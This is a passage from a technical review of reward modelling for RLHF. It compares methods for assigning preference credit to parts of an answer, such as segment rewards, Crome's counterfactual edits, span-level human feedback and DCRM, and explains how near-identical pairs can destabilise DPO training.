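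r(x, first k tokens) ≈ E[r(x, y) given x and the first k tokens]

which is the average final score of answers that begin this way. With the largest model, Qwen3 32B, accuracy halfway through the answers rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, and accuracy at the end stayed about the same, at 93.6%. When an answer listed the Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8, the score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as the correct numbers followed.

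These scores are forecasts, which limits their use for assigning credit. As with resampling, an early part gets credit for what usually follows it. If explanations that propose a set almost always lead to fast code, the score rises during the explanation even when raters care only about speed. This can happen even if the score predicts raters' preferences accurately halfway through an answer. For example, if the preferred answers in a dataset tend to share a style, the first few sentences could be enough to identify the preferred answer before the part that raters cared about has appeared.

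ProcessBench offers a more direct check, because people have marked the first wrong step in its mathematical solutions. An 8-billion-parameter model with Nikulkov's training scored 44.9 out of 100 at finding that step, slightly better than other models that had learned only from whether the final answer was right. A model trained on labels for individual steps scored 78.3, but it was nine times larger, so the labels may not account for the whole gap. In policy training, an AI judge found no difference in quality between Nikulkov's method and the standard one, with win rates of 33.7% and 34.3%. Nikulkov's method did reduce peak memory use by up to 27%, because one model could both score the answers and forecast the scores.

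### Learning a reward for each segment

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, train a reward model to score short phrases. They start a new segment wherever the language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain, because they expect words within a phrase to be easier to predict than the start of a new one. They average the segment scores to get the answer's score, and train the reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss on people's choices between whole answers.

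They then trained policies with rewards for different units of text and tested them on three benchmarks scored by AI judges. The policies trained with segment rewards did best on all three. The table gives the results for two of the benchmarks, and its AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for response length.

| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9% | 25.1% |
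| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% |

The benefit seems to come from where the policy receives the reward rather than from a better judgement of the whole answer. When Yin and colleagues gave the segment model's average score as a single reward at the end of the answer, the AlpacaEval score was 27.2%, the same as with an ordinary reward model. Using an ordinary reward model to score segments gave 14.4%, worse than no training. The method also depends heavily on adjusting for the typical reward at each position in an answer, and it scored 19.6% without any such adjustment.

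Human choices constrain only the average of the segment scores, so a single choice doesn't determine how credit is split between A's explanation and A's code, just as with an ordinary reward model. Yin and colleagues also point out that averaging is an assumption about the data, which they chose after looking at examples. One serious error in a long answer may affect a rater's judgment far more than it affects the average. Although the reward model learns from the average, the policy is trained to maximize the sum, so an extra segment can increase the reward even if it's worse than the rest of the answer.

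### Blanking out a span

SCAR gives each span of a finished answer its Shapley value by scoring the answer with different sets of spans blanked out. An exact calculation for N spans would need 2^N scores. Cao and colleagues reduce this to a number that grows with N² by arranging the spans in a tree based on grammar and treating distant branches as single blocks.

In a film review that begins "While some scenes were initially disturbing to sit through", words in the opening clause get negative credit and "powerful and moving" gets positive credit. An earlier method based on the reward model's attention weights can't assign negative credit, and here it gives much of the reward to the final full stop.

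Policies trained with SCAR averaged a reward of 9.27 on film reviews, compared with 6.86 for policies trained with a single reward at the end. The averages were 4.35 and 1.60 for summaries, and 7.31 and 6.93 for following instructions. These scores come from the reward model used in training, so they show that SCAR optimized that reward better. Other AI judges preferred SCAR's outputs to the standard method's 61.2% of the time for summaries and 56.3% for instructions, which suggests that some of the gain reflects better outputs.

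SCAR and R3HF both divide up the reward model's score, R3HF by how much the score changes at each token, but neither corrects the model's errors. Seeing how the score is divided could still help a developer find a mistake, such as too much credit for a polite closing sentence. Temporally coherent and segment-level models learn new scores, but from the same holistic labels, so they can't recover a reason for the rater's choice that those labels don't contain.

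Blanking out a span also measures something different from replacing it with the matching span from another response. In the earlier example, A's explanation added 2 points to the reward compared with B's and 0.2 compared with a third one. Blanking it out might lower A's reward by 1, which matches neither figure because it compares the explanation with having none. Training a policy that always writes some explanation requires comparing this one with the others it could have written.

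People rated complete answers, so the reward model's training data also contained no code with the explanation blanked out. The poor halfway scores that Nikulkov found suggest that ordinary reward models are unreliable on incomplete text, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR needs a reward model that can score partial text sensibly. Replacing the component with a span from a rival answer produces a complete answer, although it may contradict itself. If the same reward model scores the new answer, that model's errors remain. Correcting them takes new judgements. People can compare two answers that differ only in a component the reward model scores wrongly.

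## Training reward models on pairs with one controlled difference

A developer can add pairs of answers with one controlled difference to the training data of an ordinary reward model, which still gives each answer a single score. If the answers differ in something that should matter, such as a false claim in the explanation, training on the pair makes the model more sensitive to that difference. If they differ only in something that shouldn't matter, such as a few empty phrases, the developer labels the pair a tie, which trains the model to ignore the difference. Human raters could supply the labels, but in most of this work the label follows from the edit. For example, when a developer tells a language model to make an answer worse, the developer labels the edited version as worse.

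### Why shared content cancels

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the answer's features, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ lists the features and w their weights. Let d be the winner's features minus the loser's. The Bradley-Terry loss is −log sigmoid(w · d), and one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

η [1 − sigmoid(w · d)] d

where η is the learning rate. A feature with the same value in both answers has a zero in d, so its weight doesn't move.

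If the winner is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, d = (1, 1). Such pairs raise both weights equally and constrain only their sum. A pair that differs only in accuracy has d = (1, 0) and raises the weight on accuracy alone. For a tie, the usual loss is

−½ [log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. This loss is smallest at Δ = 0, so a tie between a long and a short version pulls the weight on length towards zero, whether it was positive or negative. If the ordinary pairs require the two weights to add up to 1, accuracy then gets all the credit.

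In a neural network the cancellation is only approximate, because changing the explanation can change how the network processes the code that follows it.

Constructed labels carry less information than labels from a panel of raters. If 73% of raters prefer the accurate version, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores that version 1 point higher than the other. If the accurate version is always labeled the winner, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. The model can therefore learn the direction of an effect from these pairs, but not its size. It has to learn from ordinary comparisons how much conciseness to give up for accuracy.

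### Recombining answers across questions

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, is an early version of this approach that needed no editing. It shuffled a preference dataset so that each question had its own two answers and four answers to other questions. The original label determines which of the question's own answers wins. Either of them beats an answer to another question, and two answers to other questions tie. If the winning answers in the data often use bold type, bold answers now also appear as losers, so bold type becomes a poor predictor of the winner.

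The rules assume that even the rejected answer is acceptable. In the paper's example, the question is what RAM stands for in computing, and the rejected answer is "Royal Air Maroc". The rules rank it above "Central Processing Unit", although both are wrong.

The method raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. Accuracy on the difficult chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. In another test, Liu, Xiong and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the winning answers in the training data. When the resulting reward models chose among many answers, the one trained on recombined data picked answers with this phrase less often.

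The recombined answers differ in almost every way. They can teach a model that an answer must address the question, but not what makes one relevant answer better than another.

### Crome

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced Crome, a method that adds answers with single-attribute edits to the training data. In its causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, the question and the writer's habits shape the answer's attributes. Only the question and the causal attributes, such as accuracy, affect the true reward. Spurious attributes, such as length, can still correlate with it, for instance because a writer who checks facts also likes bullet points. Crome edits only the causal attributes, without needing a list of the spurious ones.

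The procedure has five steps:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question with its chosen and rejected answers and names five attributes that matter for that question.
2. For each attribute, Gemini writes a degraded version of the chosen answer, which loses to the original, and an upgraded version of the rejected answer, which beats the original.
3. Further language-model prompts check that each edit clearly changed the intended attribute and nothing else.
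4. Some original and edited pairs get a new, unrelated question and a tie label.
5. A reward model trained on the original data predicts the outcome of each new pair. The pair stays only if the prediction is more than 0.2 away from the label, which is 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie.

Starting from about 60,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback, this produces a training set about 3.5 times as large. The final model minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on the original and edited pairs plus the tie loss on the others, with equal weight. (The published formula has an extra minus sign that would push tied answers apart, but the text makes the intention clear.)

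Training includes unrelated questions because a causal edit often changes spurious attributes too. A clearer answer may also be longer, so the edited pairs alone could teach the model to reward length. When the two versions are paired with an unrelated question, both are useless, and the tie label penalizes the model for preferring the longer one. But the model could satisfy every tie by rewarding length only in answers that address the question. Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar rule as the intended lesson, that bullet points should earn reward only if the content is relevant.

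They also prove that, in an idealized setting, the error in the learned weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The proof assumes perfect edits and spurious attributes that stay fixed when a causal attribute changes. The second assumption often fails, which is why the tie pairs are needed.

### What Crome improved

The table gives RewardBench accuracy for models built on Gemma 2 9B, averaged over three training runs. A pairwise model reads both answers together, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each one separately.

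| Model type | Training | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Pairwise | Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Bradley-Terry | Ordinary | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| Bradley-Terry | RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
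| Bradley-Terry | Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

The paper's headline gains over RRM, up to 5.4 points on average, 13.2 on safety and 7.2 on reasoning, are for the pairwise model. With the Bradley-Terry model, the average gain is 2.0 points, and the Chat-Hard score falls. Safety improves most with both models.

Some of the improvement may come from Gemini's judgements about what makes an answer good. When the smaller Gemma 3 27B identified the attributes and wrote the edits, the pairwise model scored 85.2%, which halved its lead over RRM. Neither baseline was trained on Gemini's judgements, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of controlled differences from the benefit of using a stronger model's judgements.

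On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where the old correlations still hold, Crome was slightly less accurate than ordinary training (74.0% against 74.6%). On a reconstruction of reWordBench, which makes changes such as paraphrasing and odd punctuation, Crome's pairwise model scored 72.7%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training. One would expect this pattern if the model relied less on superficial features.

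Crome without ties did worse on both benchmarks than every version that had them. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench average. On reWordBench, the best results came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping its own style, then labelling the two a tie.

Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. GPT-4 compared Crome's picks with the ordinary model's on the RewardBench requests. With four answers, Crome's pick won 28.1% of the time and the ordinary model's 13.9%, and the rest were ties. With 32 answers, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Crome won about 67% of the decided comparisons in both cases, so a larger N reduced ties without increasing Crome's advantage. GPT-4 was told to judge content rather than style or length, and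 Crome's training favours the same criterion.

When choosing from 32 answers to a harmful request, Crome selected one that complied 39.4% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the ordinary reward model. With two answers to choose from, Crome's rate was 32.2%. Choosing from more answers made the result less safe under every reward model tested, though safety declined more slowly with Crome.

### Separating length from content

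In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) built controlled pairs for one known bias, length. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the content, for example by adding or removing filler. Others changed the content but kept roughly the same length, for example by dropping details or replacing facts.

A reward model labels the pairs in which an answer's length was changed but its content was kept. Suppose it scores a long answer A above a short answer B. The researchers shorten A to B's length, keeping its content, and score the pair again. If B now scores higher, they conclude that length decided the original choice, and they train on B as the winner over the shortened A. They tested only pairs that the longer answer had originally won, and by this test length had decided 47% of them. When an answer's content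 is changed instead, the original is always labeled the winner over the changed version.

Kim and colleagues tested the trained model on human comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% before training to 49.3% afterwards. Guessing would score 50%, so the bias towards length has gone, but there is no evidence that the model recognizes the better answer. Its RewardBench average was also close to guessing, at 48.6% before training and 50.6% afterwards. Accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1% on ordinary chat and rose from 33.4% to 52.9% on safety.

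Kim and colleagues interpret these results as more balanced performance without a loss of overall quality. A simpler reading is that the original 3-billion-parameter model judged answers largely by length, and had little other basis for judging them once its reliance on length was removed. The policies trained on the new reward models did, however, write answers about half as long, and an AI judge preferred them slightly more often.

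### Changing the weights instead of the labels

A developer can also use edited answers solely to identify which existing comparisons are risky. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to alter the winning answer's formatting, wordiness or stock phrases while trying to preserve its content. If this changes the reward model's scores a lot, the model is probably relying on the pair's surface features, so the pair should count for less.

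Let m be the winner's lead over the loser and m_k its lead after edit k. The sensitivity s is the average of |m − m_k|, plus a penalty for edits that make the winner lose. The pair's Bradley-Terry loss then gets the weight

max(0.1, 1 − s)

If removing the formatting cuts a lead from 1.2 to 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.7 and the pair gets 0.3 of its usual weight. The edited answers never become training examples, so a bad edit can lower the weight of a good comparison but can't add a false preference to the training data.

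DynaCF has to recalculate the weights throughout training to be effective. On the hardest part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the wrong answer looks more polished, it raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 41.3% to 50.0%. Weights calculated only once, before training, lowered the score to 38.5%. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivities are a poor guide to which pairs will cause problems later.

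The formula measures changes in points rather than in probability, so cutting a lead from 6 to 5 gives the pair the minimum weight even though the predicted preference stays above 99%. Reweighting also can't separate two attributes that always occur together in the data, because every pair confounds them.

### When the constructed label is wrong

Random mistakes in constructed labels do limited damage. If 10% of the labels for an attribute are reversed at random, the loss is smallest when the model scores the output that should be preferred log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 higher than the other, so the model still learns the right direction.

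Systematic side effects are more serious because they restore the correlations that the pairs were meant to remove. One of Crome's published examples is a request for a table of two causes of global warming. To make the chosen answer less clear, Gemini deleted the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat, along with an example about forests, which also made the answer shorter and less complete. Another edit, meant only to make the answer wordier, added a claim about sunlight that contradicts the sentence before it. Both edits passed the automatic check. If less clear versions are usually shorter, the pairs again differ in both clarity and length, with d = (1, 1). Edits for conciseness make the altered answer longer instead, but nothing ensures that the two effects balance.

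Crome's filter can raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 edited pairs are mislabeled, and the first reward model ranks 60% of the other 950 correctly with high confidence. The filter would drop those 570 as too easy and keep 380. It would also keep nearly all of the 50 mislabeled pairs, because a good reward model would rank them opposite to their labels. The share of wrong labels would rise from 5% to about 12%.

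The length experiments show how a label can be wrong even when the edit follows its instructions. One edit that keeps length fixed is "elaboration", which in the published example adds the names of two hit songs to an answer about a musician's albums. This arguably improves the answer, but the training rule ranks the original higher. Kim and colleagues checked their edits with a classifier they had trained on the same edits, using the instruction as the correct label. It rejected about 1% of them, which is weak evidence that the rest were good.

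The language model may also name the wrong attributes. For the global warming question, Gemini listed format and conciseness as causal attributes, although Crome commonly uses formatting as an example of a spurious attribute. Gemini was right here because the user had asked for a table. If it made the same choice for a question where readers didn't care about format, the edited pairs would train the reward model to score formatting higher, and no human judgments of those edits would correct the mistake. Gemini also rated accuracy as three times as important as conciseness, but the loss doesn't use these ratings.

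Whether an attribute matters can depend on the request. Padding makes an answer worse for someone who asked for one sentence, so labeling the pair a tie would be wrong. Similarly, when a user asks for a table, removing it should lower the score, but DynaCF would treat the drop as a sign of a shortcut and reduce the pair's weight. Choosing attributes separately for each question, as Crome does, is better in principle, provided the choices are right.

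Human raters don't check the constructed labels in any of these methods. The most careful alternative is an independent AI check. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to decide whether an answer meets a criterion, such as containing no hallucination. DeepSeek-V3.2 edited each answer to reverse the verdict, and DeepSeek-R1 compared the two versions in both orders. A pair entered the training set only if both comparisons supported the intended label.

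Adding these pairs to ordinary labelled answers raised the judges' average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 87.9 to 90.4. Training on the pairs alone gave 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5, partly because the judges were trained on comparisons but tested on single answers.

An AI auditor can miss the same errors as the editor, and AI judges often disagreed with people about the controlled rewrites that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. It would therefore be sensible to have people compare a random sample of the edited pairs, with several raters for each pair. If each rater errs 15% of the time, as in the repeated surveys, the majority vote of three raters would still contradict about 6% of correct labels.

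### Benchmarks that cross content with style

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prioritizes content over style. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that it contains 1,327 requests, each with three correct and three incorrect answers. The three answers in each set range in style from short and plain to long and formatted. According to *RightDiff* (2026), the benchmark uses deliberately inserted errors to test whether models detect small differences in content.

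Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives a three-by-three grid. *RM-OPD* (2026) notes that evaluators calculate three accuracies from this grid. In Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. The Normal score therefore measures sensitivity to content, and the gap between Easy and Hard measures the influence of style. This design allows style to have some value but assumes that it matters less than a real error.

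*RM-Bench* (2024) introduced the test and found that even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat guessing when style favoured the wrong answer. Newer models do much better. The table combines results from Liu, Miao and colleagues with those from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which tests another way of adjusting the training data.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
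|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 40.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 36.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |

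Patterning reduced the influence of style but hardly changed the Normal score, so the model became little better at recognizing errors. DynaCF reduced the influence of style and also improved the Normal score, especially in the smaller model.

The Skywork model in the last row is a useful comparison because it has the same Qwen3-8B base as the DynaCF model above it. Skywork's developers trained it on a very large preference dataset curated by people and AI together, and it scores almost 16 points higher on Hard. Better ordinary data can therefore reduce style bias more than reweighting a smaller dataset, although a developer could do both.

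The best overall scores are higher still. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 91.5% for its own best system. The overall score is the average of the Easy, Normal and Hard scores, so the Skywork model must have got at least 78.4% of the Hard comparisons right, even if it scored 100% on the other two levels.

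## Whether localized feedback produces better policies

Finding out which part of an output caused a preference is worth the effort only if it leads to a better policy. Earlier experiments give mixed evidence that it does. Fine-Grained RLHF clearly reduced the errors it targeted but wasn't clearly better in overall quality. AI judges preferred the outputs of policies trained with SCAR, and Crome's reward models picked better answers from sets of samples. A more direct test is to collect localized and holistic feedback from the same people on the same outputs, train a policy on each kind of feedback, and ask people to compare the policies.

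### Fixing one disliked span at a time

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote pairs of long answers to demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Four raters highlighted spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list developed in a pilot study, and then chose the better answer. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per answer.

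The same Llama model then revised each answer, fixing one disliked span at a time from left to right. For answer A, a rater might mark "This works for any list" as false and the usage example as unhelpful. The first edit would correct the sentence and the second would improve the example. Each edit gives a training pair in which the later version is preferred. The 277 annotated answers produced 1,303 edits.

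These pairs come close to one-component comparisons, but no rater compared the two versions. The model could also change the surrounding text to keep it coherent, and it was instructed to fix formatting errors at every step, an off-target change that always favours the winner.

Raters rarely marked the same spans. This is less of a problem here than for a reward model that has to predict the spans, because each chain of edits follows one person's feedback. CH-Wang and colleagues also point out that a rater who leaves a fault unmarked may still agree that it is a fault.

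The researchers trained policies on different kinds of pairs built from this feedback. "Full rewrites" pair the original answer with the final version, and "first edits" pair it with the version after one correction. Four people made 263 comparisons between the policies' answers to 40 new prompts, and an AI judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The results are Elo ratings, or Bradley-Terry scores on the scale used in chess. A lead of 174 points means winning 73% of comparisons.

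| Training data | Pairs | Elo from people | Elo from AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Fine-tuning on final versions only | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary pairs | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edits | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, sampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

According to the human ratings, the policy trained on all the stepwise edits would beat the one trained on ordinary pairs 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its lead runs from 4 to 247 points, or win rates of 51% to 81%. The AI judge's interval is narrower, at 207 to 291 points. Localized feedback with rewriting therefore probably produced a better policy than ordinary comparisons, at least for this model and task.

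### What produced the gain

Edited pairs contain more information from raters than ordinary pairs do, and they give the policy better text to learn from. The two outputs in each pair also differ less, and in one case there are more pairs.

The number of pairs seems to matter little. Using all 1,303 edits instead of 277 added 14 points in the human ratings and 27 in the AI judge's, but both differences are within the margin of error.

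Better text seems to matter more, but only when it is paired with the original. A model trained on full rewrites scored 87 points higher than one trained on the same number of pairs with first edits, and the full rewrites corrected more faults. However, fine-tuning on the same final versions without the originals did not improve the model.

First edits scored 95 points lower than the sampled stepwise edits with people and 167 points lower with the AI judge, even though each pair in both sets differs by one correction. Small differences alone are therefore not enough. A first edit always corrects the earliest disliked span, so these pairs may teach the policy mostly about the openings of answers. The sampled edits come from all parts of the answers, and many start from a version that the model has already partly corrected.

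The best test of small differences compares the sampled stepwise edits with full rewrites, using the same feedback and the same number of pairs for both. People put the stepwise edits 8 points ahead, while the AI judge put them 15 points behind. The experiment therefore doesn't show that changing one component at a time helps once a developer has the final rewrite.

Under DPO, there is a mathematical reason to expect similar results from a complete chain of edits and a full rewrite. Let g₀ be the gradient of the original answer's log-probability, and g₁, g₂ and g₃ the gradients for its three successive revisions. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair equal weight, so the three edits together push the policy in the direction

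(g₁ − g₀) + (g₂ − g₁) + (g₃ − g₂) = g₃ − g₀

which is the same direction as the full rewrite. The intermediate versions cancel because each wins one comparison and loses the next. The two methods diverge later, when DPO gives more weight to the edits that the policy still ranks wrongly. CH-Wang and colleagues used a different loss for the edited pairs, so the cancellation doesn't apply exactly to their results.

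The experiment also can't isolate the value of the raters' marks. Every policy trained on edited pairs benefited from both the marks and the rewriting, and the ordinary pairs involved neither. A useful control would have been to have Llama improve its answers without any feedback. Training on edited pairs also used a different starting model and loss from training on ordinary pairs, although the researchers chose the loss that worked best for each method on separate validation data.

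Nobody checked that each edit was an improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that some intermediate versions were worse than the originals because their style or aims had become inconsistent. For example, correcting an explanation but not its code can make the two contradict each other. A full rewrite could repair the contradiction before the policy learns from it.

### Having a stronger model revise the answer

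An earlier method, CLAIR, used revisions without human feedback. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4-turbo to make minimal improvements to answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and treated each revision as better than its original. They compared this dataset with three others built from the same 32,000 prompts. In the first, GPT-4-turbo chose the better of two Llama answers. The second used existing judgements of answers from other models. The third was a control in which GPT-4-turbo wrote an answer from scratch, which was always treated as better than Llama's.

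The table shows how similar the paired answers were and the largest improvement achieved with any loss function. The researchers used two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers.

| Training pairs | Word overlap | Edit distance (characters) | MixEval-Hard, June | MixEval-Hard, August | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 43% | 1,108 | +7.7 | +6.0 | +5.1 |
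| Two Llama answers | 39% | 1,258 | +4.7 | +5.4 | +7.6 |
| Other models' answers | 18% | 1,203 | +2.7 | +4.8 | +2.9 |
| New GPT-4-turbo answers | 24% | 1,607 | +2.5 | +5.1 | +7.0 |

The control shows that a strong model's answers aren't enough to make good preference pairs. The control's best results came from fine-tuning on GPT-4-turbo's answers alone. DPO on the same pairs lowered the June score by at least 5 points at every stage of training. Revising Llama's own answers worked much better than replacing them with GPT-4-turbo's.

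CLAIR is weaker evidence that small differences help. Its pairs were only slightly more similar than two answers sampled from Llama, and an edit distance of 1,108 characters can cover many components. The pairs of Llama answers did better on AlpacaEval. They also did better with DPO on the June questions, where they improved the score by 4.0 points and CLAIR improved it by 0.6. The MixEval-Hard figures are also optimistic because they come from the best of 18 checkpoints, selected on the benchmark itself. With the best loss for each dataset, CLAIR's lead on the June questions was 1.3 points when averaged over all checkpoints.

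Later experiments suggest why the control did badly. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers, one its own and one from another model. Its average score on three benchmarks was 29.4 when either answer could be preferred, but 15.9 when the other model's answer always was. He, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy learned superficial signs of which model had written each answer, and that training suppressed its normal way of writing. A revision that keeps much of the original gives the policy fewer such signs. CH-Wang and colleagues avoided most of this problem by having the policy's own base model write the edits.

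### Choosing the most useful pairs

A developer can also look for informative differences among ordinary outputs instead of creating them. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, score each pair by

(sigmoid(r₁ − r₂) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

where r₁ and r₂ are a reward model's scores for the winner and loser, e is the number of token edits between them, and p is the gap between their log-probabilities under the starting model. A high score means that the winner is much better although the two texts are similar.

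Across training sets, the average score correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval at 0.59. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the highest-scoring pairs of its own answers raised its AlpacaEval result to 24.8%, compared with 22.8% for the pairs with the largest reward gap.

A pair with few differences is informative only if those differences affect quality, and choosing pairs by similarity alone helped little. When Huang and Goyal left out the reward gap and chose the most similar pairs, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model reached 14.8% on one benchmark, compared with 12.6% before training and 22.4% with the full formula. When they left out the edit distance instead, the model reached 24.0%, but its score on another benchmark fell.

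To measure the credit problem directly, Huang and Goyal also asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between the answers in each of 200 pairs, then counted those that were relevant to the task and favoured the winner. In the ordinary datasets, only 36% to 43% of the differences met both criteria. When they examined one trained model more closely, the changes in its writing roughly matched the mix of differences in its training pairs, including the irrelevant ones.

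The *AIR* experiments suggest that the quality gap can also be too large. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored answers from 0 to 9, and the experiments compared policies trained on pairs with different score gaps. Gaps of 2 or 3 gave the best average results, 1.3 points better than gaps of 1 and 5.4 points better than gaps of 4 or more. The quality of the answers mattered more than the gap. When gaps were similar, training on pairs whose preferred answer scored at least 8 gave results 9.4 points better than training on pairs whose preferred answer scored 6 or less.

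A single edit to a good answer may change its score by a point or less, which would put the pair in the less useful group. But small gaps probably did worse partly because the AI scorer makes errors, and those errors matter less when the label comes from a known correction. The *AIR* results are therefore stronger evidence for using pairs of good answers than against using small edits.

### Why near-identical pairs can destabilize DPO

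CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO training on stepwise edits could fail catastrophically. DPO only requires the gap between the winner's and the loser's log-probabilities to widen, so the winner can become less likely if the loser's log-probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the winner's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

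Suppose the losing version of A's explanation says "This works for any list" and the winning version says "This works for any list of hashable items". Everything before the edit is identical, so DPO's upward and downward pushes on those tokens cancel exactly, as *TAB-PO* (2026) shows. The code after the edit is also identical, but it follows a different explanation in each version. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) explains that the two pushes on such tokens are nearly equal and opposite, so DPO has little effect on them. The small difference between the pushes can still change how the policy writes code, even though the preference was not about the code.

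Cancellation seems desirable because it concentrates training on the edited words. The danger is that both versions use the same network parameters, so lowering the loser's probability can also lower the winner's. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities. One small DPO step changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to

‖g₊‖² − g₊ · g₋

*Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) derives a result of this form for video models. When the outputs are unrelated, the second term is usually small and the winner becomes more likely. When they are similar, their gradients point in nearly the same direction, and the winner becomes less likely if the loser's gradient is sufficiently longer than the winner's.

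For example, suppose the gradients have lengths 1 and 1.2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.95. The winner's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.14 = −0.14, and the loser's by 1.14 − 1.44 = −0.30. The gap widens by 0.16, so the loss falls even though both outputs become less likely. Low-probability tokens tend to have larger gradients, so inserting an artificial error into the losing version could cause this.

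The lost probability has to go to other outputs, and these can be worse than both the preferred and the rejected output. Razin and colleagues trained small models to prefer one single-word answer over another. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and made "Yes" more likely. The model represents each word as a vector, and DPO shifts the model's output along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes much of the negative meaning they share, so the difference can point towards "Yes".

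They found the same problem in safety training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, and the researchers ranked refusals above answers that complied. In more than 70% of the pairs for each model they tested, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO was meant to increase refusals, but Llama's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Mathematics may be vulnerable for a similar reason. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that few possible answers are correct, so displaced probability can easily shift to wrong ones.

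A small edit doesn't always cause displacement. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance didn't predict it, while a measure based on the model's internal states predicted it well. The measure is H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖², where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of those states over the tokens of the winner and loser. It closely resembles the gradient formula with its sign reversed. In the safety experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores on this measure raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it.

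That remedy conflicts with the purpose of one-component comparisons, because a filter that keeps only dissimilar pairs could discard the best-controlled ones. A developer can avoid the conflict by using these pairs to train a separate reward model, where a fall in both scores does no harm. The policy can then learn from complete answers it writes itself.

### Losses for similar pairs

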